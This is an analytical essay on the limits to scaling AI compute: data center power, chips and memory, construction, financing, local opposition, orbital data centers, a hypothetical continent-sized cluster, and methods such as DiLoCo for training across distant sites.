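Gulf News' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* reports that OpenAI will lease the Ohio project, on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant, for 20 years, and that Nvidia has committed $105 billion in financing support. SoftBank and its subsidiary SB Energy, which owns the project, have promised to build at least 10 GW of new power generation for it, the output of about ten nuclear plants. OpenAI expects construction to provide jobs for six years, so the full 8 GW is unlikely to be running soon. The same article gives 5 GW for Meta's Louisiana project, three times what Epoch AI expects there by 2028.

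The Arizona site is less certain. *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the county's planning commission is due to vote on December 9, 2026, and that the state's attorney general has asked it to wait. The article also cites a local report that puts the cost at $50 billion. Epoch AI's cost model gives about the same figure for the buildings and utility works alone at a 6-GW site, which would leave nothing for chips.

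### Which limit binds first?

People in the industry disagree about what will slow this growth first, partly because some are thinking of a single site and others of the world's total. Colossus 2 has computing power equal to about 7 percent of the 20 million H100e that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. A rich developer can outbid others for that many chips, but it cannot so easily buy a grid connection or a finished building. Power and construction time will therefore probably limit a single site first, at least until 2028. Chips and memory look like the tighter limit on the world's total.

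#### Power

Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* calls electricity the main bottleneck, because of slow grid connections rather than scarce energy. Before grid operators connect a new data center or power plant, they must study how it will change the flow of power, and they take applications in order of arrival. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, which summarizes a report by the rating agency Moody's, reports waits of up to ten years in some European hubs.

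Developers can avoid the queue by generating electricity on site. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel expected about half of new capacity to be powered this way by the end of the decade. He runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks orders placed with 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment. Only three of them make the large turbines used in the most efficient gas plants, but data centers can also use ship engines, converted aircraft engines and fuel cells. Dylan Patel thought these sources together would supply hundreds of gigawatts.

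His argument depends on electricity costing far less than chips. Efficient gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt. Paying $3,500 instead would add about $2.6 billion to the cost of a site with 1 GW of IT power and 1.3 GW of total power, or 7 percent of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the site itself. A developer will pay that if it can start earning a year earlier. Epoch AI similarly argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

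On-site generation can bring legal trouble, however. A Reuters investigation, cited by Voltgrid News, found that SpaceX lacked federal air permits for more than 50 gas turbines it had installed in Mississippi to power its Memphis sites. Developers could also link smaller sites where power is available. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through the example of a 10-GW training run spread across 23 locations.

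#### Chips and memory

In March 2026, Dylan Patel thought chips were already the biggest bottleneck. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, whereas Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months. He expected that by 2028 or 2029 the limit would be the Dutch company ASML, at the bottom of the chip supply chain. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on the silicon wafers that become chips.

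He calculated that producing a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes about three and a half of these machines. Nvidia's Rubin generation needs about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers per gigawatt, and each passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. Memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year.

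Manufacturers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. ASML planned to make about 70 that year and 80 the next, and could reach a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to about 700 in 2030, enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if none were used for phones and personal computers. For comparison, Dylan Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW of data center capacity in 2026.

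The ceiling could be wrong. The calculation ignores that ASML's machines keep getting faster, and Dwarkesh Patel noted that the supposed bottleneck seems to change every year. A gigawatt of chips will also do more computing in 2030 than it does now. But ASML can't expand quickly. A small group of specialists at the German company Carl Zeiss makes the roughly 18 precision mirrors in each machine, and thousands of other suppliers would have to expand too.

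Memory is already scarce. According to Key4biz, customers have reserved almost all the AI memory that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. But OpenAI's Sam Altman worries that chipmakers could produce more chips than data centers can hold. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, he warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same few customers, who can't build data centers without limit.

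#### Construction time

Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt, with Colossus 2 the quickest.

Data center construction often falls behind schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, but a year later it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028. Delays also affect companies that rent capacity. *微軟資本支出低於預期*, from Taiwan's UDN, reports that Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion because outside providers delivered data center capacity late. So far, these delays support Altman's view more than Dylan Patel's.

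Labor is part of the problem. Some 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-GW Abilene site. At the same ratio, building 100 GW at once would take over 400,000 workers, and the United States has perhaps 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel called labor a "humongous constraint" but expected builders to ease it by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers, with their power and cooling equipment, before shipping them.

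#### Money

In late 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Epoch AI now uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and $12 billion to buildings, land and utility works. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated the cost at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At $38 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2 represents an investment of about $47 billion, and Fairwater Wisconsin will cost about $86 billion.

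Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. It cited Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion construction program when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders supplied nearly all of the $50 billion. The largest loan, $34.5 billion, pays for over 1 GW of Google's TPU chips, which a separate company owns and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are sold, will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on most of that $30 billion and 8.5 percent on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks Broadcom's support and which they recover last.

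Investors became more nervous in the autumn. IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026) reports that South Korea's stock index fell 7.6 percent on October 15, as worries about AI investment hit the country's two big memory makers. It also reports free cash flow, the money left from operations after investment, of minus $61.8 billion at Amazon, minus $4.8 billion at Alphabet and minus $5.4 billion at Oracle. Fakti.bg reports that shares in the data center company IREN fell 42 percent in a month, and that its larger competitor CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in one quarter.

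The largest companies have not cut back. At the end of October, after the Korean fall, Alphabet still expected to invest over $300 billion in 2027, up from a little over $200 billion in 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives a forecast that investment by nine large cloud companies will grow 60 percent in 2027. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* suggests they will find customers for what they build. But they are spending more than they earn. Moody's calculates that the five largest American cloud companies and CoreWeave generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June 2026, and that their 2026 investment should exceed $800 billion. It thinks most of them can borrow more, but warns that higher financing costs could eventually slow them down.

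Capital therefore seems to limit smaller builders first. CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda rent out chips and borrow heavily to buy them, and The Information introduced a panel of their executives by calling capital, rather than compute, the primary bottleneck. Capital will start to matter for the very largest sites around 2030. On the ten-month trend, the largest site would reach 23 GW in the middle of that year and cost about $870 billion. That is more than those six companies' combined investment in 2026, if the total ends up near Moody's figure.

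#### Local opposition

In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). The map also cites a Pew Research Center finding that the share who think data centers are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 percent in January to 54 percent in the summer. DCD reported that voters across the country approved local moratoria and restrictions in November 2026.

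Opposition has stopped few of the largest projects so far. The map shows eight projects that are contested, blocked or cancelled and 96 that are running or under construction, though the list of eight was compiled by hand and may be incomplete. A company that meets resistance in one county can try another, and Dylan Patel expected that developers would always find somewhere to build in Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico. Finding a site gets harder as projects grow, because a project of several gigawatts also needs power plants, and pipelines and transmission lines that cross many people's land.

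### Data centers in orbit

If power, land and consent run short on Earth, developers could put chips in space, where solar panels can run almost continuously. Dylan Patel says Elon Musk wants to launch 100 GW of chips a year by 2028 or 2029, but Patel thinks space data centers won't make sense this decade. He estimates that energy makes up only 10 to 15 percent of the cost of a cluster, so free power would save little. About 15 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need attention after installation, and some have to go back to the manufacturer, which would be harder to do in orbit. Testing chips on the ground, taking the system apart and launching it could also delay their use by six months, a tenth of their working life if they last five years. Owners will want to avoid that delay as long as chips are the scarce input.

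Cooling is a further difficulty, because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and can only radiate it. A perfect radiator at 60 °C gives off about 700 watts per square meter from each side, so a gigawatt of chips would need at least 0.7 square kilometers of two-sided panels. If the satellites weighed 10 kg per kilowatt, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes and need 100 launches of 100 tonnes each. Musk's 100 GW a year would then take 27 launches a day.

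### A cluster that covers a continent

All the sites above are tiny next to the cluster that Sutskever's phrase suggests. For a rough comparison, suppose solar farms cover 1 percent of North America, an area about the size of the United Kingdom, and all their electricity goes to one cluster.

| Quantity | How to get it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 1 percent of 24.7 million km² | 247,000 km² |
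| Average power | 10 W per square meter | 2.5 terawatts (TW) |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s |
| Training compute in 100 days | peak speed × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds | 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Cost | $44 billion per GW | $110 trillion |

The power figure is plausible for a sunny region, where sunlight averages about 200 watts per square meter over day and night. Panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, and they cover perhaps a quarter of a solar farm because the rows need space between them, which leaves 10 watts per square meter of land. Northern Canada would yield much less. The total of 2.5 TW is about 70 percent of the world's average electricity output of roughly 3.5 TW, and about 80 times the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates it would take to run every AI chip sold through 2025.

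The speed per watt also fits existing sites, which range from 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt at New Carlisle to 2.4 × 10¹² at Abilene. But those figures count only IT power. If cooling and losses add 30 percent, the solar farms can support 1.9 TW of computing hardware. At the average efficiency of the five largest sites, that hardware would reach about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which is still close to the figure in the table.

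The cost needs more correction. At Epoch AI's newer figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 1.9 TW of hardware would cost about $73 trillion. Solar farms and batteries to run the chips at night might add about $16 trillion, at $1 per watt of panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour of storage. The total would be around $90 trillion, or three-quarters of the world's annual output. There would be enough land for many clusters like this at once, but nobody could pay for several.

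Making the chips would be as hard as paying for them. At Dylan Patel's ceiling of 200 GW of chips a year, chipmakers would need more than nine years to supply 1.9 TW. If chips last five years, the first ones would fail long before the last arrived, and the working stock could never exceed 1 TW without more factories or longer-lived chips.

Such a cluster would hold about 2.5 billion H100e by the table's figures, 1,700 times as many as Colossus 2. Its 100-day training run would use 26,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's. By the corrected formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, that much compute could remove about 84 percent of the avoidable loss left at Grok 4's scale. To achieve this, the developer would have to find about 5,000 trillion tokens of text, more than 300 times what Meta used for Llama 3. The cluster would make a greater difference after training. Under the same assumptions that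 gave 7.5 million copies on 1.5 million H100e, it could run over 12 billion copies of the model, more than the number of people alive.

Covering the whole continent would multiply the power and cost by a hundred, to 250 TW and about $10,000 trillion, and leave no room for farms, forests or cities. Most of the surface would be solar panels, because data centers need far less land than the panels that power them. At Abilene's density, the buildings for a 2.5-TW cluster would fit into about 7,500 square kilometers. If data centers alone covered the continent at that density, they would release some 8,000 TW of heat. Averaged over the Earth's surface, that is about 16 watts per square meter, roughly four times the warming effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide.

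If the power record kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's present size, a single site would reach 2.5 TW in early 2036 and 250 TW in 2041. A cluster could reach the speed in the table sooner, because chips would improve in the meantime. If the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months, it would reach 2.5 billion H100e in early 2033.

These dates are weak forecasts because they extend about two years of data over a decade or more. In that time, companies could enlarge sites by diverting chips, grid capacity and cash from other uses, but much of that slack is now gone. If the ten-month trend continued, one site would reach 183 GW by the end of 2032. It would cost $7 trillion and need nearly a year of the world's chip production at Dylan Patel's ceiling.

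The sites under construction fall short of the trend in power. If the record kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's 1.25 GW, it would reach about 4 GW by spring 2028, but the largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW. Growth from 1.25 GW to 2.3 GW in that time would mean a doubling every 20 months. At that pace, a single site would not reach 2.5 TW until about 2045.

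## Can one training run be spread across a continent?

A developer that wants more power for one training run than any single site can supply must combine sites. All the chips in a training run work on the same set of weights, so the updates each site computes from its share of the data have to reach the others. This requires very fast links between sites. Training also has to continue when chips fail, which would happen every few seconds in a cluster of millions of chips.

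### One training step at several sites

In data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model. The sites divide each batch of text among themselves, and each uses its share to work out how the weights should change. The result, called the gradient, is a long list with one number for each weight. The sites then combine their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical.

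As in inference, the chips that share one copy of the model must be close together, because they exchange results at nearly every layer. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so it is the natural choice over long distances.

If every site sent its whole gradient to every other site, the links would carry the same information many times over. In a ring all-reduce, each site communicates only with its two neighbors. With 23 sites, for example, the gradient is cut into 23 pieces that all travel at once. Each site adds its own numbers to a piece as it passes, and once a piece contains every site's contribution, the total continues around the ring until all the sites have it. If data flow in both directions, the exchange takes about as long as one trip around the ring plus the time to send one full gradient over a link:

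time per exchange = d/v + gN/W

- d is the length of the ring, and v the speed of light in optical fiber, about 200,000 km per second.
- N is the number of parameters, and g the number of bits for each number in the gradient, usually 16.
- W is the bandwidth of each link, in bits per second in each direction.

A developer can shrink the second term by paying for more fiber. The first is a matter of geography.

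### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

Epoch AI applied this to a training run using 100 times as much compute as Grok 4's. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, between Illinois and Georgia, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. It imagined a data center next to each plant and 4,800 km of fiber joining them in a ring. The 10 GW in the example includes cooling and other overhead.

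| Quantity | How to get it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 51,000 racks × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| Training compute in 100 days | peak speed × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Number of steps | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per step | 8.64 million seconds ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Propagation delay | 4,800 km ÷ 200,000 km per second | 24 milliseconds |
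| Time to send the gradient | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second | about 190 milliseconds |
| Time per exchange | delay + sending time | about 220 milliseconds |

The model has 72 trillion parameters but uses only 4 trillion for each token. An exchange takes less than 5 percent as long as a step, so the exchanges would add at most five days to the 100-day run. The delay might be shorter, because the sites can start sending the first parts of the gradient while still computing the rest.

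Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 0.2% of the roughly $240 billion needed for the buildings and racks.

Existing links between AI data centers are much slower. In July 2026 the networking company DriveNets (2026) announced a link of 111 terabits per second between two sites 84 km apart, which it called the first commercial deployment of its kind. At that speed, each exchange in the 10-GW example would take about ten seconds, twice as long as the computing, and the run would last around 310 days.

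Distance matters less than bandwidth here. A ring from coast to coast and back would be about 9,000 km long, which would raise the delay from 24 to 45 milliseconds and the total exchange time to about 240 milliseconds. That is still no more than 5 percent of the time a training step takes.

### How large can a batch be?

The result depends most on the batch size. The sites have 4.8 seconds between exchanges only because each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, and nobody has shown that training works with batches that large. The largest batches in DeepSeek-V3's training had 63 million tokens.

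A gradient is an estimate from a sample of text. Adding text to the batch makes the estimate more accurate, but once it is accurate enough, more text brings little. The point where this happens is the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B/b)

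Here b is the batch size and B the critical batch size. At b = B, a step makes half the progress that an infinitely large batch would allow. Doubling the batch from there doubles the computing per step and raises the progress to two-thirds of that limit, an increase of one-third.

The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because the closer the model is to right, the more text it takes to show how it should still change. Researchers disagree about how fast it rises. Epoch AI extrapolated from a study in which it grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with only the sixth root of training compute, and somewhat faster for models that use few of their parameters at a time. For the model in the example, their rule gives a critical batch size of about 130 million tokens. The table shows how much the assumed growth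 rate matters if the sites stop computing during each exchange.

| Tokens per batch | Where the figure comes from | Time per step | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | Epoch AI's extrapolation | 4.8 seconds | 105 days |
| 130 million | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule | 0.56 seconds | about 140 days |
| 63 million | DeepSeek-V3's largest batch | 0.27 seconds | about 180 days |

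With the smallest of these batches, even infinite bandwidth could not bring the loss below 5 percent, because the 24-millisecond delay alone takes up 9 percent of a step. A run of 140 or even 180 days might still be worthwhile if the alternative were no run.

Pre-training is also the hardest workload to spread across sites. A developer with this much compute would use much of it to generate synthetic data and to run the model on reinforcement learning problems, and neither needs much communication between sites.

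### Why companies still prefer one large site

Epoch AI concludes that spreading a run over dozens of sites is feasible, but expects companies to do it only when they can't get enough power in one place. Each long link adds a point of failure. The software has to schedule work and save progress across all the sites, and the developer has to obtain permits and find construction workers in many places. A single large site is also safer if training methods change. It can use any method that works across distant sites, but some methods that work at a single site don't work across distant ones, and the next important method might need constant communication.

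Power companies, by contrast, tend to prefer several smaller customers to one huge one. If an AI company goes bankrupt, a utility can find a new buyer for 300 MW much more easily than for 10 GW. Moving 10 GW to one place is also difficult in the United States, where even the largest power-line corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing American grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers if they agreed to cut back their power use for 22 hours a year, though that capacity is scattered.

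Epoch AI expects companies to expand single sites as far as they can, and to spread training runs above 10 GW across several sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Some companies may keep using single sites for longer. The developer Crusoe says its site in Wyoming could eventually reach 10 GW by itself.

### Exchanging updates less often

Developers can also reduce what the sites have to send. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own text for H steps without contacting the others. The learners then compare their weights with those they all started from, average the changes, and use the average for one larger "outer" update:

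new v = μ × old v + average change

new weights = old weights + η × new v

Here v is a running memory of earlier changes, and μ and η are constants the developer chooses. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the outer update would just average the learners' weights. Keeping a memory works better because it strengthens changes that recur in successive rounds. The learners communicate once every H steps instead of every step, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H.

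Plain DiLoCo still sends everything in one burst while the learners wait. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, cuts the model into fragments and sends them one at a time in the background. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) describes a third version, which uses 24 fragments and sends one per step, so each part of the model gets an outer update every 24 steps.

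In the 10-GW example, one fragment of the 72-trillion-parameter model would be about 48 terabits, and the link would have a full 4.8-second step to carry it. That would require about 10 terabits per second, less than a tenth of the capacity that DriveNets reports, instead of 6,000. Compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 would divide the requirement by four again. In a test on a small model, compressing to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09 percent, while compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

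In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2026) also tested the method over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the Midwest, South, West and Great Plains of the United States. The links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centers can often get from existing internet connections. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data center, and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism over the same links.

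The factor of 20 is weak evidence about how a company would train a large model in practice. The gradient of a 12-billion-parameter model is about 190 gigabits, which takes 40 to 100 seconds to send at those speeds, so ordinary data parallelism was bound to perform very badly. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would arrange faster links in advance. The more useful finding is that the distributed run lost almost no time, so a developer could add idle chips at distant sites without first building a new network. Volunteers have used related methods to train models over the internet.

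### Chips that fail

Decoupled DiLoCo is mainly designed to handle hardware failures, which become a serious problem in very large clusters even when all the chips are in one place. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 2.4 million has one every 13 seconds.

In ordinary data parallelism, all the chips work in lockstep, so one failed chip can stop all the others, and a slow one can hold them back. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Dylan Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes a run at ByteDance in which a few chips gradually slowed down and cut the whole cluster's utilization from 40 percent to 30. In a cluster of a million chips, that would be like leaving 250,000 idle.

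Decoupled DiLoCo removes the need for learners to keep in step with one another. They send their fragments to a central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. After a short grace period, the syncer combines whatever has arrived without waiting for the rest. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. If a chip fails, only its own learner has to stop and regroup. A learner that has been away for a long time copies the current weights from a healthy one and resumes training.

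Douillard and colleagues simulated this for clusters far larger than any they could use, assuming one failure per chip per year. The table shows the share of cluster time spent on useful work.

| Learners | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unable to continue without the failed chips | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| 1, able to continue without them | 88% | 69% | 40% |
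| 4 | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

As a rule of thumb, a cluster with M learners does as well as a single learner with 1/M as many chips. For example, sixteen learners with 2.4 million chips in total do about as well as one learner with 150,000.

The second row is the fair comparison, because Google's existing software can drop failed chips and continue. A chart in Douillard's announcement uses the first row's method instead, so at 1.2 million chips it shows 27 percent against 88 percent for eight learners. With the second row's method, the comparison is 58 percent against 88 percent. The failure rate is also arbitrary. With more reliable chips, all the figures would be higher and the advantage of many learners would be smaller.

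Independent learners can also join partway through. In one test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the number of learners doubled for half of the run's computing. This cut the training time by a quarter, the most possible, while ordinary data parallelism saved no time because reorganizing took so long. The learners can use different generations of chips. A company could therefore add older sites to a run, or sites where chips are idle at night.

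### Does the model get worse?

Learners that train separately for a while diverge, and averaging their changes may produce a worse model than synchronizing them at every step. The evidence is mixed, and all of it comes from small models.

Douillard and colleagues trained models with up to 9 billion parameters, and those trained with eight learners scored about the same as those from ordinary training. Their longest test of resilience used a 5-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens, with simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. The model's average score on text benchmarks was 69.8, compared with 69.7 for ordinary training under the same failures.

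Two other groups did find a loss. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a 550-million-parameter model on eight workers, with an exchange every 100 steps. It was somewhat worse than a model trained the ordinary way after pre-training, and much worse after fine-tuning. The ordinary model scored 33 percent on MMLU and the DiLoCo model 25 percent, which is what guessing would give. Switching back to ordinary training after pre-training did not help. Acker and colleagues suspect that the workers' internal representations had drifted too far apart for later training to repair.

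*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a training run across three supercomputers with different hardware. With 1,000 steps between exchanges, communication added only 6 percent overhead. But the finished model had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the difference in loss is about 0.21. Acker and colleagues report a similar difference of 0.15 to 0.20.

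Those are large increases in loss. By the corrected formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, using a hundred times Grok 4's compute would lower the loss by only 0.026. If training at many sites raised a frontier model's loss by 0.2, the extra chips would not come close to making up for it.

The penalty would probably be much smaller at the frontier. Both studies used tiny models and went longer between exchanges than Google did, and earlier research on DiLoCo found that the penalty shrinks as models grow. The penalty also disappeared with more training in Google's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, where DiLoCo was slightly behind after 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead after 1.3 trillion. Douillard and colleagues checked Acker and colleagues' finding by fine-tuning their own 5-billion-parameter models and saw no collapse. The DiLoCo model did worse on a test of knowledge (18.6 percent against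 21.4) but better at school mathematics (35.4 percent against 23.8).

The number of learners is a bigger worry. In the same paper, going from eight learners to sixteen left a 2-billion-parameter model's text score unchanged but lowered its average on image benchmarks from 37.6 to 33.6. In the simulation of 2.4 million chips, sixteen learners kept the chips busy 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for eight, but they may also produce a slightly worse model. The paper suggests that larger models and more training text would reduce this drop in quality. None of these experiments tests that near frontier scale. The trillion-token run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of Grok 4's training compute.

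### What companies have done so far

The largest published test over a long distance used ordinary data parallelism. In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, first in one data center in Chicago and then with half of the chips in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Utilization fell only from 51 to 49 percent. To reduce traffic between the sites, the chips at each site first combined their gradients. The two sites then exchanged the totals, in chunks and while other work continued, and distributed the result locally.

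A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to Ashburn and back, about twice what the distance alone would require, because cables take detours and the equipment along the way adds delay. If the delay on the 4,800-km ring in the 10-GW example were also about twice the minimum, each exchange would take about 240 milliseconds instead of 220, so the conclusion would hold. But the test used only 3,072 chips, compared with the roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents used to train Grok 4.

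Google has trained frontier models across multiple sites, though apparently over shorter distances. Patel and colleagues report that it trained Gemini 1 Ultra at several data centers. It also split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several buildings, which Epoch AI believes were close together. Google has clusters of campuses suited to this, such as three sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha that are about 24 km apart, with a fourth some 80 km away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio also joins chips in several buildings, and Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on the first part of it.

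Other companies have more ambitious plans. In 2024 Patel and colleagues reported that OpenAI and Microsoft planned to link very large campuses and run giant training jobs across the whole country. Microsoft has since described a network for training across "multiple, geographically diverse" regions of its Azure cloud service. Epoch AI connects this plan with the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Microsoft started up in April 2026, according to InfoCity's *Microsoft запустил Fairwater* (2026).

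Network suppliers are preparing for such plans. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes new equipment from Cisco and Marvell for "scale-across" networking, which links separate buildings, campuses or regions. Google's new Virgo network lets a whole campus work as one machine. Companies now routinely combine neighboring buildings, but the public evidence for training across 1,000 km or more still comes from runs far below frontier size.

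### The latency ceiling

Even a cluster in one building cannot train an arbitrarily large model in a fixed time, because some of the work must be done in sequence. Each training step can start only after the previous one finishes. Within a step, each layer needs the previous layer's output, first going forward through the model and then going backward, when the chips compute the gradient.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph turned this into an upper limit. They treat a model as L blocks, each of which needs two matrix multiplications in each direction, so a step involves 4L multiplications in sequence. Each takes at least a time t, however many chips share the work, because chips need a few microseconds to start a calculation and a few more to pass on the result. A step therefore lasts at least 4Lt. If the developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of b tokens, the run has 20N/b steps. The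 shortest possible training time is

T = 4Lt × 20N/b = 80NLt/b

Solving for N gives the largest model that anyone can train in time T:

N = bT/(80Lt)

They assume 100 blocks, batches of 4 million tokens, 9 microseconds per multiplication and a run of three months. Each step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so the largest model that can be trained in that time has about 430 trillion parameters. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters needs 120N² FLOP, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP at this size.

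The links between chips become a bottleneck before that. If a cluster grows while the batch and the model stay the same, each chip's share of the work shrinks faster than the data it has to exchange. Similarly, if you cut a cube into eight smaller cubes, each has an eighth of the volume (the work) but a quarter of the surface (the data to exchange), so the ratio of communication to work doubles. The table gives the resulting thresholds for three-month runs on H100 chips.

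| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 40 | ordinary links between servers start to leave chips idle |
| 3 × 10³⁰ | 6,000 | latency leaves chips idle even if the links are much faster |
| 2 × 10³¹ | 40,000 | no number of chips can finish the run in time |

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would pass the first threshold around the end of 2027 and the last in early 2032. Developers may run out of money first, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

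The ceiling depends heavily on the batch size, as the 10-GW example did. The maximum compute is proportional to (b/L)², so batches ten times larger raise it a hundredfold. The main estimate assumes that batches and depth grow at about the same rate as models get bigger, which leaves b/L constant. Suppose instead that b/L grows as C^a, where C is training compute. The ceiling then becomes

C_max = C₀ × (C₁/C₀)^(1/(1 − 2a))

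where C₁ is the original ceiling, 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and C₀ is the size of the run from which the growth is measured, 3 × 10²³. Results that DeepSeek published in 2024 imply that a is about 0.2. The exponent is then 1.67, and the ceiling rises to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the whole world consumes in a year, so latency would no longer matter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider such fast growth in batch size rather optimistic. Wider models with fewer layers would also help, but they found little research on how much quality this would cost.

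The calculation leaves out hardware failures and assumes the chips are close together. Distance lowers the ceiling because a signal takes about 45 milliseconds to go from coast to coast and back. Adding that to every 3.6-millisecond step would make the steps more than 13 times as long, so the largest possible model would be 13 times smaller and would take about 180 times less compute to train. With 4-million-token batches, the ceiling for a coast-to-coast run that synchronizes at every step is therefore only about 10²⁹ FLOP. DiLoCo avoids most of this slowdown because its learners keep computing while their updates travel.

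### One run or many on a continent-covering machine

The hypothetical cluster powered by solar farms on 1 percent of North America could perform 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP in 100 days. Whether a single run could use all of that depends on which view of batch sizes is right. With 4-million-token batches, a single run in lockstep could use only about 1 percent of the cluster.

The prospects are much better under Epoch AI's square-root rule. A run on 5,000 trillion tokens could use batches of about 1.7 billion tokens, which leaves three seconds per step. The model would have about 430 trillion parameters. Exchanging its gradient within 5 percent of a step would require links that carry about 66 petabits per second, eleven times as much as in the 10-GW example. Those links would be a minor expense next to a cluster costing $90 trillion.

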